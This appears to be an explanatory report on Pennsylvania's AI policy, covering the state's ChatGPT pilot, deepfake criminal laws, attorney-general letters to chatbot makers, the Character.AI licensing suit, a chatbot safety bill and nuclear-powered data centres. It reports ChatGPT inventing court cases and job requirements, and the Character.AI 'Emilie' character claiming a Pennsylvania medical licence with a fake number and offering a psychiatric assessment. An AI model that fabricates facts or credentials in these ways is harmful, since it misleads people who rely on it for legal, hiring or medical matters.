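# Pennsylvania's AI policy: generative AI in state offices, deepfake and chatbot law, and data centres

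## Setting rules for generative AI in state offices and testing ChatGPT

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. The best-known example is OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Since 2023 Pennsylvania has used generative AI in its own offices and made harmful uses of it a crime. It has also pressed chatbot companies over children's safety and tried to attract the data centres that run AI, with no single official in control of all these efforts.

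Executive orders from Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat in office since January 2023, bind only the agencies under him, and this includes his 2026 order on data centres. Creating a new crime requires an act of the General Assembly, the state legislature. Until late 2026 Democrats held its House and Republicans its Senate, so bills needed support from both parties to pass. On 3 November 2026 Democrats won a 26–24 majority in the Senate and at least 111 House seats, as Skillman (2026) reported in *Pennsylvania Senate flips to Democrats, giving Shapiro a trifecta*. Voters elect the attorney general separately, and that office did not need the governor's consent to send its letters to chatbot makers.

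Bodies outside the state government make many of the decisions about electricity. An organisation called PJM plans and operates the grid and runs the power markets in Pennsylvania and all or part of twelve other states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the terms on which power plants and large users connect to the grid. Both use megawatts (MW), or millions of watts, to measure how much power a plant can produce or a data centre can draw.

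### Executive Order 2023-19

Shapiro began with the agencies under the governor's jurisdiction, which do not include the courts, the legislature, the attorney general or any county or city. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Executive Order 2023-19* (2023), which he signed on 20 September 2023, defines generative AI as technology that uses predictive algorithms to create new content, including audio, code, images, text, simulations and videos. This definition excludes software that scores or sorts people without creating content. The order covers such software only indirectly, by requiring the Office of Administration, which runs personnel and information technology for the state, to consider the order's values wherever its work involves "technologies that enable automated decision-making".

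Agencies must weigh these ten values when they design, buy or use a generative AI tool. Several impose specific duties. Under accuracy, agencies must confirm that a tool's output is correct and verifiable, and the Office of Administration must write policies for auditing it. Equity and fairness forbids unlawful discrimination and requires testing for bias. Privacy protects users' rights, while safety and security makes the Office of Administration responsible for guarding the data that residents and businesses provide. Employee empowerment includes a duty to create training. Under transparency, public-facing services must disclose their use of AI and "what Bias testing was done, if any". The phrase "if any" fits poorly with the fairness value's testing requirement, since an agency that had done no testing could satisfy the disclosure rule by saying so.

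The other four are closer to aims. Agencies are meant to keep up with a changing technology (adaptability), bring promising uses forward (innovation), and use the tools to support their core work (mission alignment). The Office of Administration is meant to fit its rules to the context and not burden people needlessly (proportionality).

The order created the Generative AI Governing Board to apply its ten values. The board's twelve members are all state officials or their designees. Five come from the governor's immediate circle, including his chief of staff and general counsel. The others are the secretary of administration, who chairs the board; the chiefs of information technology, information security, data and privacy; and the deputy secretaries for procurement and workforce development. The board meets monthly. When an agency asks to use a generative AI tool, the board reviews the tool's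 bias and security and how well the request fits the ten values, then makes a recommendation. It also advises on purchasing, where the order favours describing a problem to vendors over prescribing a solution.

Under the order, the board can make recommendations but cannot veto a tool. The order does not reserve a seat for a union, an outside expert or a resident, although the board must offer labour organisations a way to submit input and may call on specialists from companies and universities.

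The order requires the Office of Administration to train employees who use generative AI and to convene a working group that will recommend updates to the state's IT policies. It sets no deadline or budget for this work. It also names no forbidden uses, requires no public list of the tools in use, and sets no penalty for violations. Under its closing clause, nobody acquires a right enforceable in court against the state. The strictness of the rules therefore depended on the policies written under the order.

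The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Timeline of AI Milestones* dates the first policies on employees' use of generative AI to September 2023 and the board's first meeting to October. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh joined as a partner in the same month as the order. Pennsylvania State University followed, and its centre for applied AI agreed to advise the board, according to the Commonwealth's *Building on Governor Shapiro's Executive Order* (2023). That release, dated 20 October, also mentions a website for collecting employees' views.

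The policy contains the prohibitions missing from the order. As Hakas (2025) described it in *More Pa. government agencies are turning to AI. Critics say that's risky*, the policy bars staff from letting generative AI make decisions for them and from entering private data, and requires them to review and verify its output. The state reviews the policy every year, which makes the rules easy to update or loosen.

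### How the pilot ran

The governing board recommended a trial, and in January 2024 Shapiro announced one with OpenAI, the company's first such arrangement with a state government. The trial used ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for organisations, whose terms keep OpenAI from training its models on what users enter. StateScoop's *Pennsylvania buys enterprise ChatGPT licenses through unique pilot with OpenAI* (2024) reports that the Office of Administration would start with 50 licences, that other agencies would later get another 100, and that permitted tasks included editing text, drafting job descriptions, writing code and finding conflicts in the state's employee policies. Staff could not enter personally identifiable information, and residents would not interact with ChatGPT directly.

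Ordinary state purchasing was too slow for a product that changed every few months, so Pennsylvania officials used a limited-term purchasing policy written for pilots to contract with OpenAI quickly. The state's Office of Administration describes the process in *Empowering Pennsylvania's Workforce with Generative AI*, an entry for a national award.

The fullest account of what happened next is the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025). The steps were these:

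1. In January 2024 the state emailed everyone in the Office of Administration and invited them to take part. From the volunteers, staff picked one cohort by hand so as to cover a range of job types. It started in March.
2. From August 2024 the state admitted the remaining volunteers from that office on a rolling basis and invited employees of other agencies as capacity allowed. They formed four more cohorts. In all, 175 people in 14 agencies received access.
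3. Participants went through live onboarding and got guidelines for use. OpenAI led workshops on writing prompts, and the state held weekly office hours and small sessions on particular work problems.
4. Each participant received a survey every other week for about eight weeks. Researchers ran weekly focus groups, open to all, and interviewed selected people during the first phase.
5. An exit survey closed the pilot in March 2025.

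The surveys received 599 responses from 136 people, a little over four each on average. Of those people, 56 responded in the first phase and 80 in the second. The other 39 participants gave no direct feedback.

The state assessed its own pilot, with a research team inside its digital office, CODE PA, collecting and analysing the answers. Carnegie Mellon did not provide an outside evaluation, and its role was smaller than the publicity around the results might suggest. Its Block Center for Technology and Society advised the state and supervised six graduate students. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Shapiro Unveils AI Pilot Program Results at Carnegie Mellon*, the students compared Pennsylvania's goals and processes with those of neighbouring states and built a tool to help employees match a problem to a suitable kind of AI.

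Hakas reported that the state paid $108,000 for licences, training and support. That comes to about $617 a participant. Neither the pilot report nor the award entry includes a cost.

### What participants reported

Over 85% of participants called their experience somewhat or very positive, and 48% had never used ChatGPT before. Those who answered the exit survey estimated that they spent 35 minutes a day using it and saved 95 minutes a day.

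Drafting and other help with text was the most common use, making up 36% of the uses that participants reported in the biweekly surveys. Research and learning about new topics made up 27%, summarising 13%, and coding and spreadsheets 8%. Of the uses that participants described as most helpful, 58% involved tasks that took under 15 minutes.

A personnel specialist built a custom version of ChatGPT that could draw on 3,600 position descriptions to help with questions about how to classify a job. An employee working on security policy had ChatGPT draft a rule on privileged user access from a federal standard, compared the draft with the state's existing rule, and found a few provisions worth adding. Others used it to help consolidate 93 IT policies, totaling more than 500 pages that vendors had to comply with, into 34.

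ChatGPT's share of the larger administrative gains is harder to determine, because nobody has separated its effect on hiring times from that of a broader campaign to reduce them. At the press conference on the results, Shapiro said that simpler job descriptions written with the tool had cut hiring and onboarding from 90 days to 60, according to StateScoop's *ChatGPT saving staff 8 hours per week, Pennsylvania governor says*. The Pennsylvania Office of Administration reports a fall from 90 to 58 days and attributes it to the broader campaign, to which the work on job classification contributed.

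Writing, brainstorming and summarising topped both the list of tasks ChatGPT did well and the list of tasks at which it fell short, partly because people tried them so often. The tool also invented links when asked for sources, garbled text from PDF files and could not reliably edit an image. It sometimes hallucinated, meaning that it stated falsehoods as fact. One participant who asked for court cases directly on point found that the cases did not exist or did not contain the law described, and concluded that "when it came to legal issues, the answers were almost never correct". Another discovered, only by checking, that it had made up the years of legal experience that certain posts required, an error that could turn away qualified applicants if it appeared in a published job notice.

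On average, participants expected to use ChatGPT for six tasks but reported using it for about half as many. The researchers attributed the shortfall to inaccuracy, habit, lack of time to learn, a steep learning curve and doubts about what data staff could enter. The doubts about data persisted even though the state already had a policy and contract terms on the subject. By the end, 30% of participants were "superusers" who applied the tool to many tasks, 18% used it steadily for one or two, and 48% used it occasionally. The other 4% did not use it, though the researchers thought the true share was higher because people who gave up on ChatGPT may also have ignored the surveys.

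### Testing the 95 minutes

The 95-minute average is based on estimates from memory, and no one timed a task with and without ChatGPT. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's pilot report doesn't give the number of people who answered the exit survey, or a median or range, so a minority of enthusiasts could have raised the average. Respondents reported correcting drafts throughout the pilot, and it is unclear whether they subtracted that time from their estimates. The participants were volunteers, most of whom had a postgraduate degree, and the researchers warned that the group did not represent the state's workforce.

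The test also had no comparison group. Volunteers in the Office of Administration who missed the first cohort in March 2024 waited until at least August for access. The state could have used them as a rough control by measuring their work over those months alongside that of the people who already had ChatGPT, though staff had chosen the first cohort by hand rather than at random.

The pilot report presents the figure as average daily minutes. The award entry is more exact, tying both numbers to days when participants reported using ChatGPT. A state release, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *ICYMI*, has the same qualification.

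Shapiro told reporters that saving 95 minutes a day came to eight hours a week. That is about right for someone who uses ChatGPT every working day, but nearly half of the participants were occasional users. Someone who used it three days a week would save 4 hours 45 minutes, an average of 57 minutes per working day. If everyone who gave feedback followed that pattern and the 39 people who gave none saved nothing, the average across all 175 participants would fall to about 44 minutes. Both assumptions are illustrative because the state published no count of days of use, but they show how much the headline figure depends on things the state did not measure.

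Later coverage has tended to repeat the figure of eight hours a week as a finding. Nihill (2026), in *How Pennsylvania achieved a successful AI rollout*, attributes it to the state's report, which does not contain it. In the same article, Maddy Dwyer, an analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, praises the pilot for its clear metrics. Her praise suits the time savings much less well than the state report's account of barriers and errors, which is unusually candid for a government publication.

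The nearest comparison is in North Carolina, where the state treasurer's office gave ChatGPT to 36 employees in the spring of 2025. The NC Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer's Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports savings of 30 to 60 minutes a day or more, up from 15 to 30 minutes at the start. Researchers at North Carolina Central University analysed the data. The lower range overlaps with Pennsylvania's figure after adjusting for days without use, but this is weak confirmation. The North Carolina office modelled its trial on Pennsylvania's and collected only 38 surveys. Both states also relied on self-reports and warned that their participants were unrepresentative, so both estimates could be too high.

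Pennsylvania probably did not need a precise estimate of time saved to justify buying licences. It now pays $25 a month for each one, and an employee who saves an hour a month roughly covers that price. The estimate matters more when officials use it to plan staffing or promise faster services. For those purposes, the difference between 95 minutes and 44 is large.

### After the pilot

When Shapiro presented the results, he promised that more employees would get more tools from 1 June 2025 (Trotter, 2025, *Shapiro touts AI program for state employees during visit to Carnegie Mellon*). That September he opened the tools to any qualified employee, as the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania announced in *Governor Shapiro Positions Pennsylvania as a National Leader in Responsible AI*. To qualify, staff must complete a course on responsible use from InnovateUS, which trains public employees for free.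 They can then use ChatGPT Enterprise or Microsoft's Copilot Chat.

By April 2026, more than 3,000 employees in 35 agencies were using generative AI in their daily work and another 6,500 were in training, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government*. The state's timeline for the same month instead lists over 3,000 employees as having completed the training. Some of them may seldom use the tool, as the pilot's occasional users suggest, so the count is safer as a measure of access than of daily use. It amounts to just under 4% of the roughly 80,000 people who work under the governor.

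By August 2026, 721 of the more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state employees using AI had ChatGPT Enterprise, the product the state had tested, at a cost of about $216,000 a year. Most employees used tools that cost the state nothing extra. These figures come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI*.

According to the same article, Steve Catanese, who heads Local 668 of the Service Employees International Union, feared for his members' jobs when the pilot began and asked the state for an agreement. The local represents 10,000 state workers. Talks over the following winter produced a public letter and an agreement with the union. In the letter, Shapiro set out eight principles and wrote that he was adopting AI "not with the agenda of substituting Commonwealth employees with AI". The agreement commits the state to having human workers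 oversee and review what generative AI produces, and affirms that a public employee is a person. Miller and Conti-Cook (2025), who had advised the union on the deal, called it groundbreaking in *Bargaining Victory*.

The agreement commits the state to a named party, Local 668, while the executive order makes no such commitment to anyone. Catanese told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the protection was not guaranteed forever, but that almost no other public servants in the country had any. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, warned that a human reviewer helps only if trained well enough to notice errors that are not obvious. A subtly wrong summary of a benefits rule would be harder to catch than the pilot's invented court cases, which anyone could easily catch by looking them up.

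Shapiro also set up a joint group of union members and managers from the Department of Human Services, which meets regularly to discuss new uses of AI. Caseworkers' comments in the group contributed to changes to COMPASS, the state's online system for benefit applications. Under hiring guidance from March 2026, recruiters may use generative AI to draft and summarise but not to decide whom to hire. Applicants may use it to practise but not to answer interview questions.

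Pennsylvania repeated the 95-minute figure in its April 2026 announcement without a new survey of time saved. Its new figures cover narrower systems. Since October 2025, the Department of Human Services has used AI to check documents that clients upload and warn them when an image is blurred or irrelevant. By April, it had scanned nearly 400,000 documents and flagged about 120,000 (30%). These counts come from a working system and do not rely on anyone's memory, but the state did not publish how many warnings were correct or how much sooner clients got a decision.

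The Department of Labor & Industry rebuilt its unemployment chatbots in June 2025. They use AI to interpret questions, reply only with pre-approved answers from staff, and pass anything else to a person. The number of customers the benefits chatbot handled without passing them to a person rose by about 65%. Without the total number of users before and after, that could reflect either better answers or more traffic. The count might also include customers who gave up halfway.

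## Prosecuting deepfakes and acting against chatbot makers

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that passes for a real person or event. Pennsylvania has passed two criminal laws against harmful deepfakes. Act 125 of 2024 covers sexual images, and Act 35 of 2025 covers fraud and other injury. Officials have acted against chatbot makers using warning letters and a licensing law written for human doctors.

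### The Lancaster case

In 2023 and 2024 two 14-year-old boys at the private Lancaster Country Day School made about 350 fake nude or sexual images. They merged images of adults with photographs of girls they knew, which they took from yearbooks, social media and video chats, as Scolforo (2026) reported in *Two private school boys get probation*. The girls were 48 classmates and 12 acquaintances, according to The Express' *Lancaster County teenagers admit to using AI to create nude images* (2026).

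State law at the time covered this conduct poorly. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 125* (2024) shows the earlier rules because it prints the words it deleted. The offence of sharing intimate images protected only the sharer's current or former partner, which left out classmates. The law on sexual abuse of children covered a "computer depiction" of a child in a sexual act or a simulation of one, but a defence lawyer could argue that a girl whose face someone had pasted onto an adult's body had taken part in neither.

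Prosecutors charged the boys anyway in December 2024, about three weeks before Act 125 took effect. In March 2026 both admitted 59 felonies, so no court had to decide how far the older law reached. Heidi Freese, who defended one of the boys, said those questions would be settled "on a different day in a different case".

The judge, Leonard Brown, gave each boy probation and 60 hours of community service and barred them from contacting the victims. He said adults would probably have gone to state prison, and that he had heard neither boy apologise. The probation lasts six months and the boys must pay $12,000 towards counselling, according to Downard (2026), *Punishment handed down to Lancaster County teens who made AI-generated nude photos*. If they stay out of trouble, the court can erase the case from their records after two years.

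The school's responsibility is still in dispute. The school had received a tip about the images, but the district attorney announced in 2024 that she would not charge it, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. The head of school and the board president had resigned the month before. In July 2026 the school asked a court to dismiss the families' lawsuit, arguing that it had met its legal duties, according to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026).

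Thirteen students and 18 parents filed a revised complaint in federal court on 23 November 2026. They allege that the anonymous tip came in November 2023 and that the boys kept making images until at least May 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026). If that is right, a prompt report could have spared some of the girls. The families are also suing up to ten AI companies that they have yet to identify.

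### Act 125 of 2024

Shapiro signed Act 125 on 29 October 2024, and it took effect on 28 December. It changed two main offences in the state's criminal code, Title 18.

Section 3131, which covers sharing intimate images, now makes it an offence to disseminate an "artificially generated sexual depiction" of anyone, whether or not they are the offender's partner, with intent to harass, annoy or alarm another person. The image must appear to "authentically depict" someone nude or in sexual conduct that never happened. Its production must also have depended substantially on technical means, such as AI or photo editing software, rather than on a human impersonator. The offence is a second-degree misdemeanour if the person shown is an adult and a first-degree one if that person is a minor. The section does not criminalise making such an image of an adult and keeping it private.

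Section 6312, on sexual abuse of children, is much stricter. It applies the same test of apparent authenticity to images of under-18s in a prohibited sexual act, which includes nudity shown for sexual gratification. Knowingly distributing or possessing this material, or intentionally viewing it, is a felony, and prosecutors do not have to prove intent to harass. The act also replaced the term "child pornography" with "child sexual abuse material" throughout the code.

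Section 6312 has two exceptions that matter for AI. Minors do not break it by possessing a picture, real or generated, of themselves alone and nude. AI developers are exempt if they report generated abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after learning of it. The developer exception doesn't mention those who deliberately generate such material to test a model's safeguards.

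The attorney general's office brought its first charge under the new provisions in 2025, against a 22-year-old York County man. Agents found 29 files of suspected AI-generated material on a phone in his home, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday's Child Predator Unit Files its First A.I.-Involved Child Sexual Abuse*. He faced 33 felony counts of possession, some for images made without AI. Lehigh County prosecutors won a conviction on one possession count against a Bethlehem defendant, whose sentencing was due on 15 December 2025, according to *Congressman Mackenzie Applauds use of AI Legislation in Conviction* (2025), from Congressman Ryan Mackenzie's office.

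Both announcements exaggerate the earlier gap in the law. Attorney General Dave Sunday said that his office previously could not prosecute AI cases like the York County one, and Lehigh County's district attorney said that using AI to make abuse material had gone "unpunished". But the Lancaster prosecution went ahead under the older law. Act 125 did change the law, but by less than the two officials suggested. It removed a plausible defence and made it a crime to share sexual fakes of people other than a partner.

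The act did not say whether teachers and others legally required to report suspected child abuse must report AI-generated images made by another child. Lancaster administrators reportedly stayed silent because of this gap (Downard, 2025, *Pa. bill closing 'gap' for AI-generated child sexual abuse materials*). On 19 November 2025 the state Senate unanimously passed Senate Bill 1050, which would require such reports. Downard's March 2026 article on the Lancaster sentences says the bill "further clarified the law", which suggests that the House passed it too.

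It is also unsettled whether the First Amendment allows prosecutions under section 6312 over wholly synthetic images. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that appeared to show minors but involved no real child. Section 6312 does not expressly require a real child either, so a defendant could invoke that ruling. Prosecutors usually reply that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whoever it shows. That only partly helps them here, because section 6312 does not require them to prove obscenity, and the court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that states cannot punish people merely for possessing obscene material at home. The free-speech argument is much weaker for images like the Lancaster ones, which used the faces of real girls.

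Pennsylvania's rule for taking images down is separate from its penalties for making them. It covers only child sexual abuse material and gives an internet provider five business days to act after the attorney general notifies it. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 also covers images of adults and gives websites 48 hours from a victim's notice.

Families may also find local police and schools unprepared. At a round table in March 2026, the mother of one of five ninth-grade victims at Radnor High School said that neither the police nor the school had known how to respond, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Holds Roundtable Discussion with Attorney General Sunday*. *Deep Fake Images and Sextortion*, state guidance from the Office of School Climate and Well-Being, advises families to report first to law enforcement and then to the school, and not to download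 or forward the images.

### Act 35 of 2025

Act 125 has no bearing on a fake that isn't sexual. Shapiro signed a broader law on 7 July 2025, and it took effect on 5 September. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 35* (2025) added section 4101.1, which creates the offence of digital forgery. It applies to a "forged digital likeness", meaning a computer-generated image or voice recording of a real, identifiable person that meets four conditions:

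1. Someone made or altered it to closely resemble a genuine image or recording of that person.
2. It misrepresents the person's appearance, speech or behaviour so much that it changes their fundamental character.
3. It is likely to deceive a reasonable person.
4. The person did not consent to its creation and distribution.

Prosecutors must then prove that the defendant created the likeness and distributed it as genuine, and knew or reasonably should have known that it was forged. They must also prove that the defendant intended to defraud or injure someone, or to help another person do so. This wording does not seem to cover someone who only forwards another person's fake.

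Under Pennsylvania's digital forgery law, the ordinary offence is a first-degree misdemeanour, punishable by up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It becomes a felony, punishable by up to seven years and $15,000, only when the fake is part of a scheme to defraud, coerce or steal money or property. The law firm Crowell & Moring set out these maximums in *Forged Faces, Real Liability* (2025). The Governor's Office, however, announced in *Governor Shapiro Signs New Digital Forgery Law, Protecting Pennsylvanians from AI Scams* that the law made it a third-degree felony to use AI fakes to injure or scam people.

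The act exempts constitutionally protected activity, police officers doing their jobs, internet services, and anyone who provides or develops the technology used to make a fake. Nothing in the statute takes the exemption away from technology companies that intentionally facilitate a fake, although Crowell & Moring write that they would lose it. Defendants have a defence if they took reasonable steps to tell viewers or listeners that the likeness was not genuine.

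The public record shows much less enforcement of Act 35 than of Act 125. The state's guidance to schools covers both laws but mentions charges only under Act 125.

### Four cases under both acts

Suppose a caller clones a grandson's voice and plays the recording to his grandmother to ask for bail money. Act 125 does not apply because nothing sexual is involved. The call is a felony under Act 35 because the caller made a convincing fake of a real person's voice to get money. Software that changes a scammer's voice live during a call is a harder case, because the definition covers an "audio recording" and a defence lawyer could argue that live speech is not one.

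A parody video of a mayor that is clearly labelled as AI-made is probably legal under both acts, because its maker did not present it as genuine and satire is usually protected speech. If a stranger crops out the label and reposts the clip, the original maker can still point to the label as a reasonable step. The stranger could be liable if the cropping counts as creating a new forgery and the stranger intended to injure the mayor.

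A man who posts a sexual deepfake of an adult colleague to humiliate her commits a second-degree misdemeanour under Act 125. If he passes it off as real, Act 35 may allow a more serious charge, a first-degree misdemeanour, if humiliation counts as an "injury", which the section does not define. If he threatens to release the deepfake unless she pays, the offence could become a felony once he has distributed it to someone. Labelling it "fake" would help him under Act 35, but Act 125 has no matching defence.

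If the victim is a 15-year-old classmate, section 6312 applies as long as the image shows a prohibited sexual act. The maker commits a felony by knowingly keeping the image, even without sending it, and so does a friend who knowingly saves a copy. Act 35 adds little here. If the maker is also a minor, the case would normally go to juvenile court, as in Lancaster, and may end in probation. Act 125 also extended a separate offence, for minors who send sexually explicit images, to cover generated ones.

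### Letters to chatbot makers

Both deepfake laws target people who misuse AI tools. Sunday, acting independently of the governor, wrote two letters about what chatbot makers owe their users, especially children who use AI companions, which are chatbots built to hold a continuing, personal conversation.

In August 2025 Attorney General Dave Sunday joined 44 attorneys general in writing to Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Replika and other companies. They were responding partly to a Meta policy that had allowed its AI to hold sexualised conversations with minors. The attorneys general warned the companies that they would answer for harm to children, but their request was vague. They asked the companies to "exercise judgement" when reviewing their policies, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025).

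Sunday and his counterparts from New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the second letter, dated 10 December 2025, which 42 attorneys general signed. Its 13 recipients included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity AI, as well as smaller names in companion and role-playing chatbots (Character Technologies, Chai AI, Nomi AI, Replika and Luka). This letter was more specific, calling for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings to consumers. It cited several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California. The signatories asked the companies to arrange meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey and to commit to changes by 16 January 2026 (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025).

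A company could ignore either letter without penalty. The governor's office mentioned the December letter in its account of the March round table, two months after the deadline, but listed no commitments from any company. A letter can still put a company on notice, which makes it harder to plead ignorance later. *Pennsylvania sues AI chatbot as state lawmakers wrestle with stricter regulations* (Downard, 2026) reports that the December letter warned that chatbots' conduct might violate state laws.

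The attorney general can investigate companies and sue them under the state's Unfair Trade Practices and Consumer Protection Law. A case against a chatbot maker might resemble the one Sunday brought against TikTok in August 2026. He accused the company of misrepresenting its safeguards and content to get a rating suitable for children as young as 13, according to Law360's *Pennsylvania AG Joins TikTok Child Harm Enforcement Blitz*. Such a claim depends on what a company told the public, so it would work best against a chatbot maker that had advertised protections it did not have.

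### The suit against Character.AI

Shapiro's administration used a different law. In February 2026 the Department of State, which licenses professionals, set up a task force of 12 employees to look for chatbots posing as licensed professionals. By May it had received 18 complaints from the public, as White (2026) reported in *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*. The department would not name the task force's members.

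On 1 May the Pennsylvania Department of State and the State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies in Commonwealth Court. The company runs Character.AI, a service where users create characters for others to talk to. The department's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

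The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could assess him for medication, she replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". She also claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid number. By mid-April users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

The state's argument rests on the Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine or to "hold forth" as authorised to do so. The state does not have to show that anyone suffered harm. If the court finds a violation, it must order the company to stop. The petition asks for that order but not for money. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office said in *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* that it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continued.

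Character Technologies declined to discuss the lawsuit but said users create the characters for entertainment. Every chat carries a disclaimer that the character is fictional, and the company warns users not to rely on characters for professional advice. According to the law firm Dechert, part of the company's position is that someone who knows a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

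The reliance argument would be stronger in a suit for damages, where a patient has to show harm. Here the company's better argument is probably that a fictional doctor does not "hold forth" as licensed, any more than an actor in a hospital drama does. The state can answer that an actor does not ask viewers about their symptoms and offer them an assessment. It is also unclear who is practising medicine, since a user wrote the character and the company's model produced its replies. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

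White (2026) found in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* that chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI also gave a reporter false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. Under the same conditions, ChatGPT, Claude and Google Gemini did not claim to be licensed. Kindroid explained that a model playing a doctor invents a licence number just as it would invent a patient's history. Replika said it had "taken measures" in response to concerns raised by the lawsuit, but did not say what they were. This is some sign that the case has influenced companies the state has not sued.

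### The SAFECHAT bill

A licensing suit can stop a chatbot from posing as a doctor, but not from encouraging a teenager to self-harm. Senate Bill 1090 would address that danger directly. Its short name, SAFECHAT, stands for Safeguarding Adolescents from Exploitative Chatbots and Harmful AI Technology. The Senate passed the bill 49 to 1 on 17 March 2026.

The bill would require safeguards against content that encourages self-harm, suicide or violence, and operators that detect high-risk language would have to direct users to crisis services, according to Senator Nick Miller's office (2026). When an operator knows that a user is a child, it would have to remind the child at least every three hours that the companion is not human and that they should take a break, according to Broad + Liberty's *Pennsylvania Senate passes AI chatbot safety bill* (2026). The attorney general would enforce the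 law, with civil penalties of up to $10,000, according to The Keystone's *Pa. Senate passes bill regulating AI chatbots used by children and teens*.

Under the reminder rule, an operator that never learns its users' ages may never have to send a reminder. Shapiro's own proposals would address this weakness by requiring age verification and parental consent for AI companions, but adults would also have to prove their age to use the service.

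A federal executive order against state AI laws exempts those that protect children, so it is unlikely to be SAFECHAT's main obstacle. White reported that the bill went to a House committee in March and had not received a vote there by June. Pennsylvania's two-year legislative session ended on 30 November 2026, and bills that had not passed both chambers by then lapsed. Unless the House passed SAFECHAT in time, its supporters will need to introduce a new bill in 2027.

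## Powering data centres from the Susquehanna and Three Mile Island nuclear plants

AI data centres use large amounts of electricity day and night, which suits nuclear plants because they run almost constantly. Amazon is buying power from Susquehanna, a working plant in north-eastern Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, that closed in 2019. The state government had little control over either deal, since both depended on federal regulators and PJM, the regional grid operator.

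### Two ways to supply a data centre

A power plant's meter records what the plant sends to the grid. A data centre next door can connect on the plant's side of that meter and draw power that never reaches the grid. The industry calls this supply "behind the meter" and the data centre a "co-located load". If a reactor produces 1,260 MW and the data centre draws 240 MW, the meter records 1,020 MW.

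A data centre behind a power plant's meter can avoid transmission charges. In PJM, the charge for standard service depends on how much power a supplier's customers use when demand in their area reaches its annual peak, according to FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024). The Susquehanna data centre's use did not count towards that total, so its owner paid for private lines at the site but not for the wider grid. If the plant stops, such a data centre has to shut down or run its own generators, unless it has permission to draw power from elsewhere.

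The other way is to connect the data centre to the local utility's lines and sign a contract with the plant. The plant sells its output over the public grid, and the data centre draws from that grid and pays transmission charges like other customers. PJM includes the data centre's demand when planning new lines. If the plant stops, other plants keep the data centre running, and the contract determines who pays for the replacement power. The main drawback is that a large new customer may have to wait years for grid upgrades.

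### The dispute over Susquehanna

Talen Energy owns 90% of Susquehanna, which has two reactors of 1,260 MW each. In 2023 FERC accepted an agreement that allowed 150 MW of co-located load behind each reactor, or 300 MW in all. In March 2024 Talen sold the data centre campus beside the plant to Amazon's cloud computing business for $650 million. Power Magazine's *FERC Blocks PJM Proposal to Expand Amazon Data Center Load* reports that Amazon committed to buying power in steps of 120 MW over several years, with a one-time option to stop at 480 MW. The full campus could use 960 MW.

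In June 2024 PJM asked FERC to let the co-located load rise from 300 to 480 MW. PJM had found that the plant could divert 480 MW without a material effect on the grid, but that diverting more would require upgrades.

| Amount | Share of the 2,520 MW plant | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | 12% | Co-located load that FERC had already accepted |
| 480 MW | 19% | The 2024 request |
| 960 MW | 38% | The full campus |
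| 1,920 MW | 76% | Talen's 2025 contract with Amazon, over the grid |

Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP), which own utilities across PJM's territory, objected that other customers would have to cover grid costs that Amazon avoided. They estimated these costs at $58 million to $140 million a year, S&P Global reported. Talen's subsidiary Susquehanna Nuclear replied that the calculation was "not worth the digital bandwidth it takes to transmit it", according to Utility Dive, and that it ignored the benefit of a customer paying for its own delivery equipment. Two other owners of nuclear plants, Constellation and Vistra, argued that no costs would shift to other customers because the data centre would take nothing from the grid.

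The $140 million figure is a poor estimate of what other customers stood to lose. It applies the local utility's charges and taxes to all 480 MW, although FERC had already accepted 300 MW. The additional 180 MW accounts for about $52 million if the total is divided proportionally. The estimate also treats every charge Amazon avoided as a cost to someone else. That is reasonable if Amazon would otherwise have connected to the grid in the same area, but if it would have built outside PJM, other customers would not have benefited from its payments anyway.

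The utilities had a stronger argument that the data centre would still depend on the grid. A nuclear plant needs outside electricity to operate, and its output does not normally vary with a customer's demand, so other plants have to balance supply and demand. PJM's independent market monitor called full isolation an "illusion". Exelon and AEP also pointed out that one of the reactors had an unplanned outage in November 2023, apparently without any data centre load switching off.

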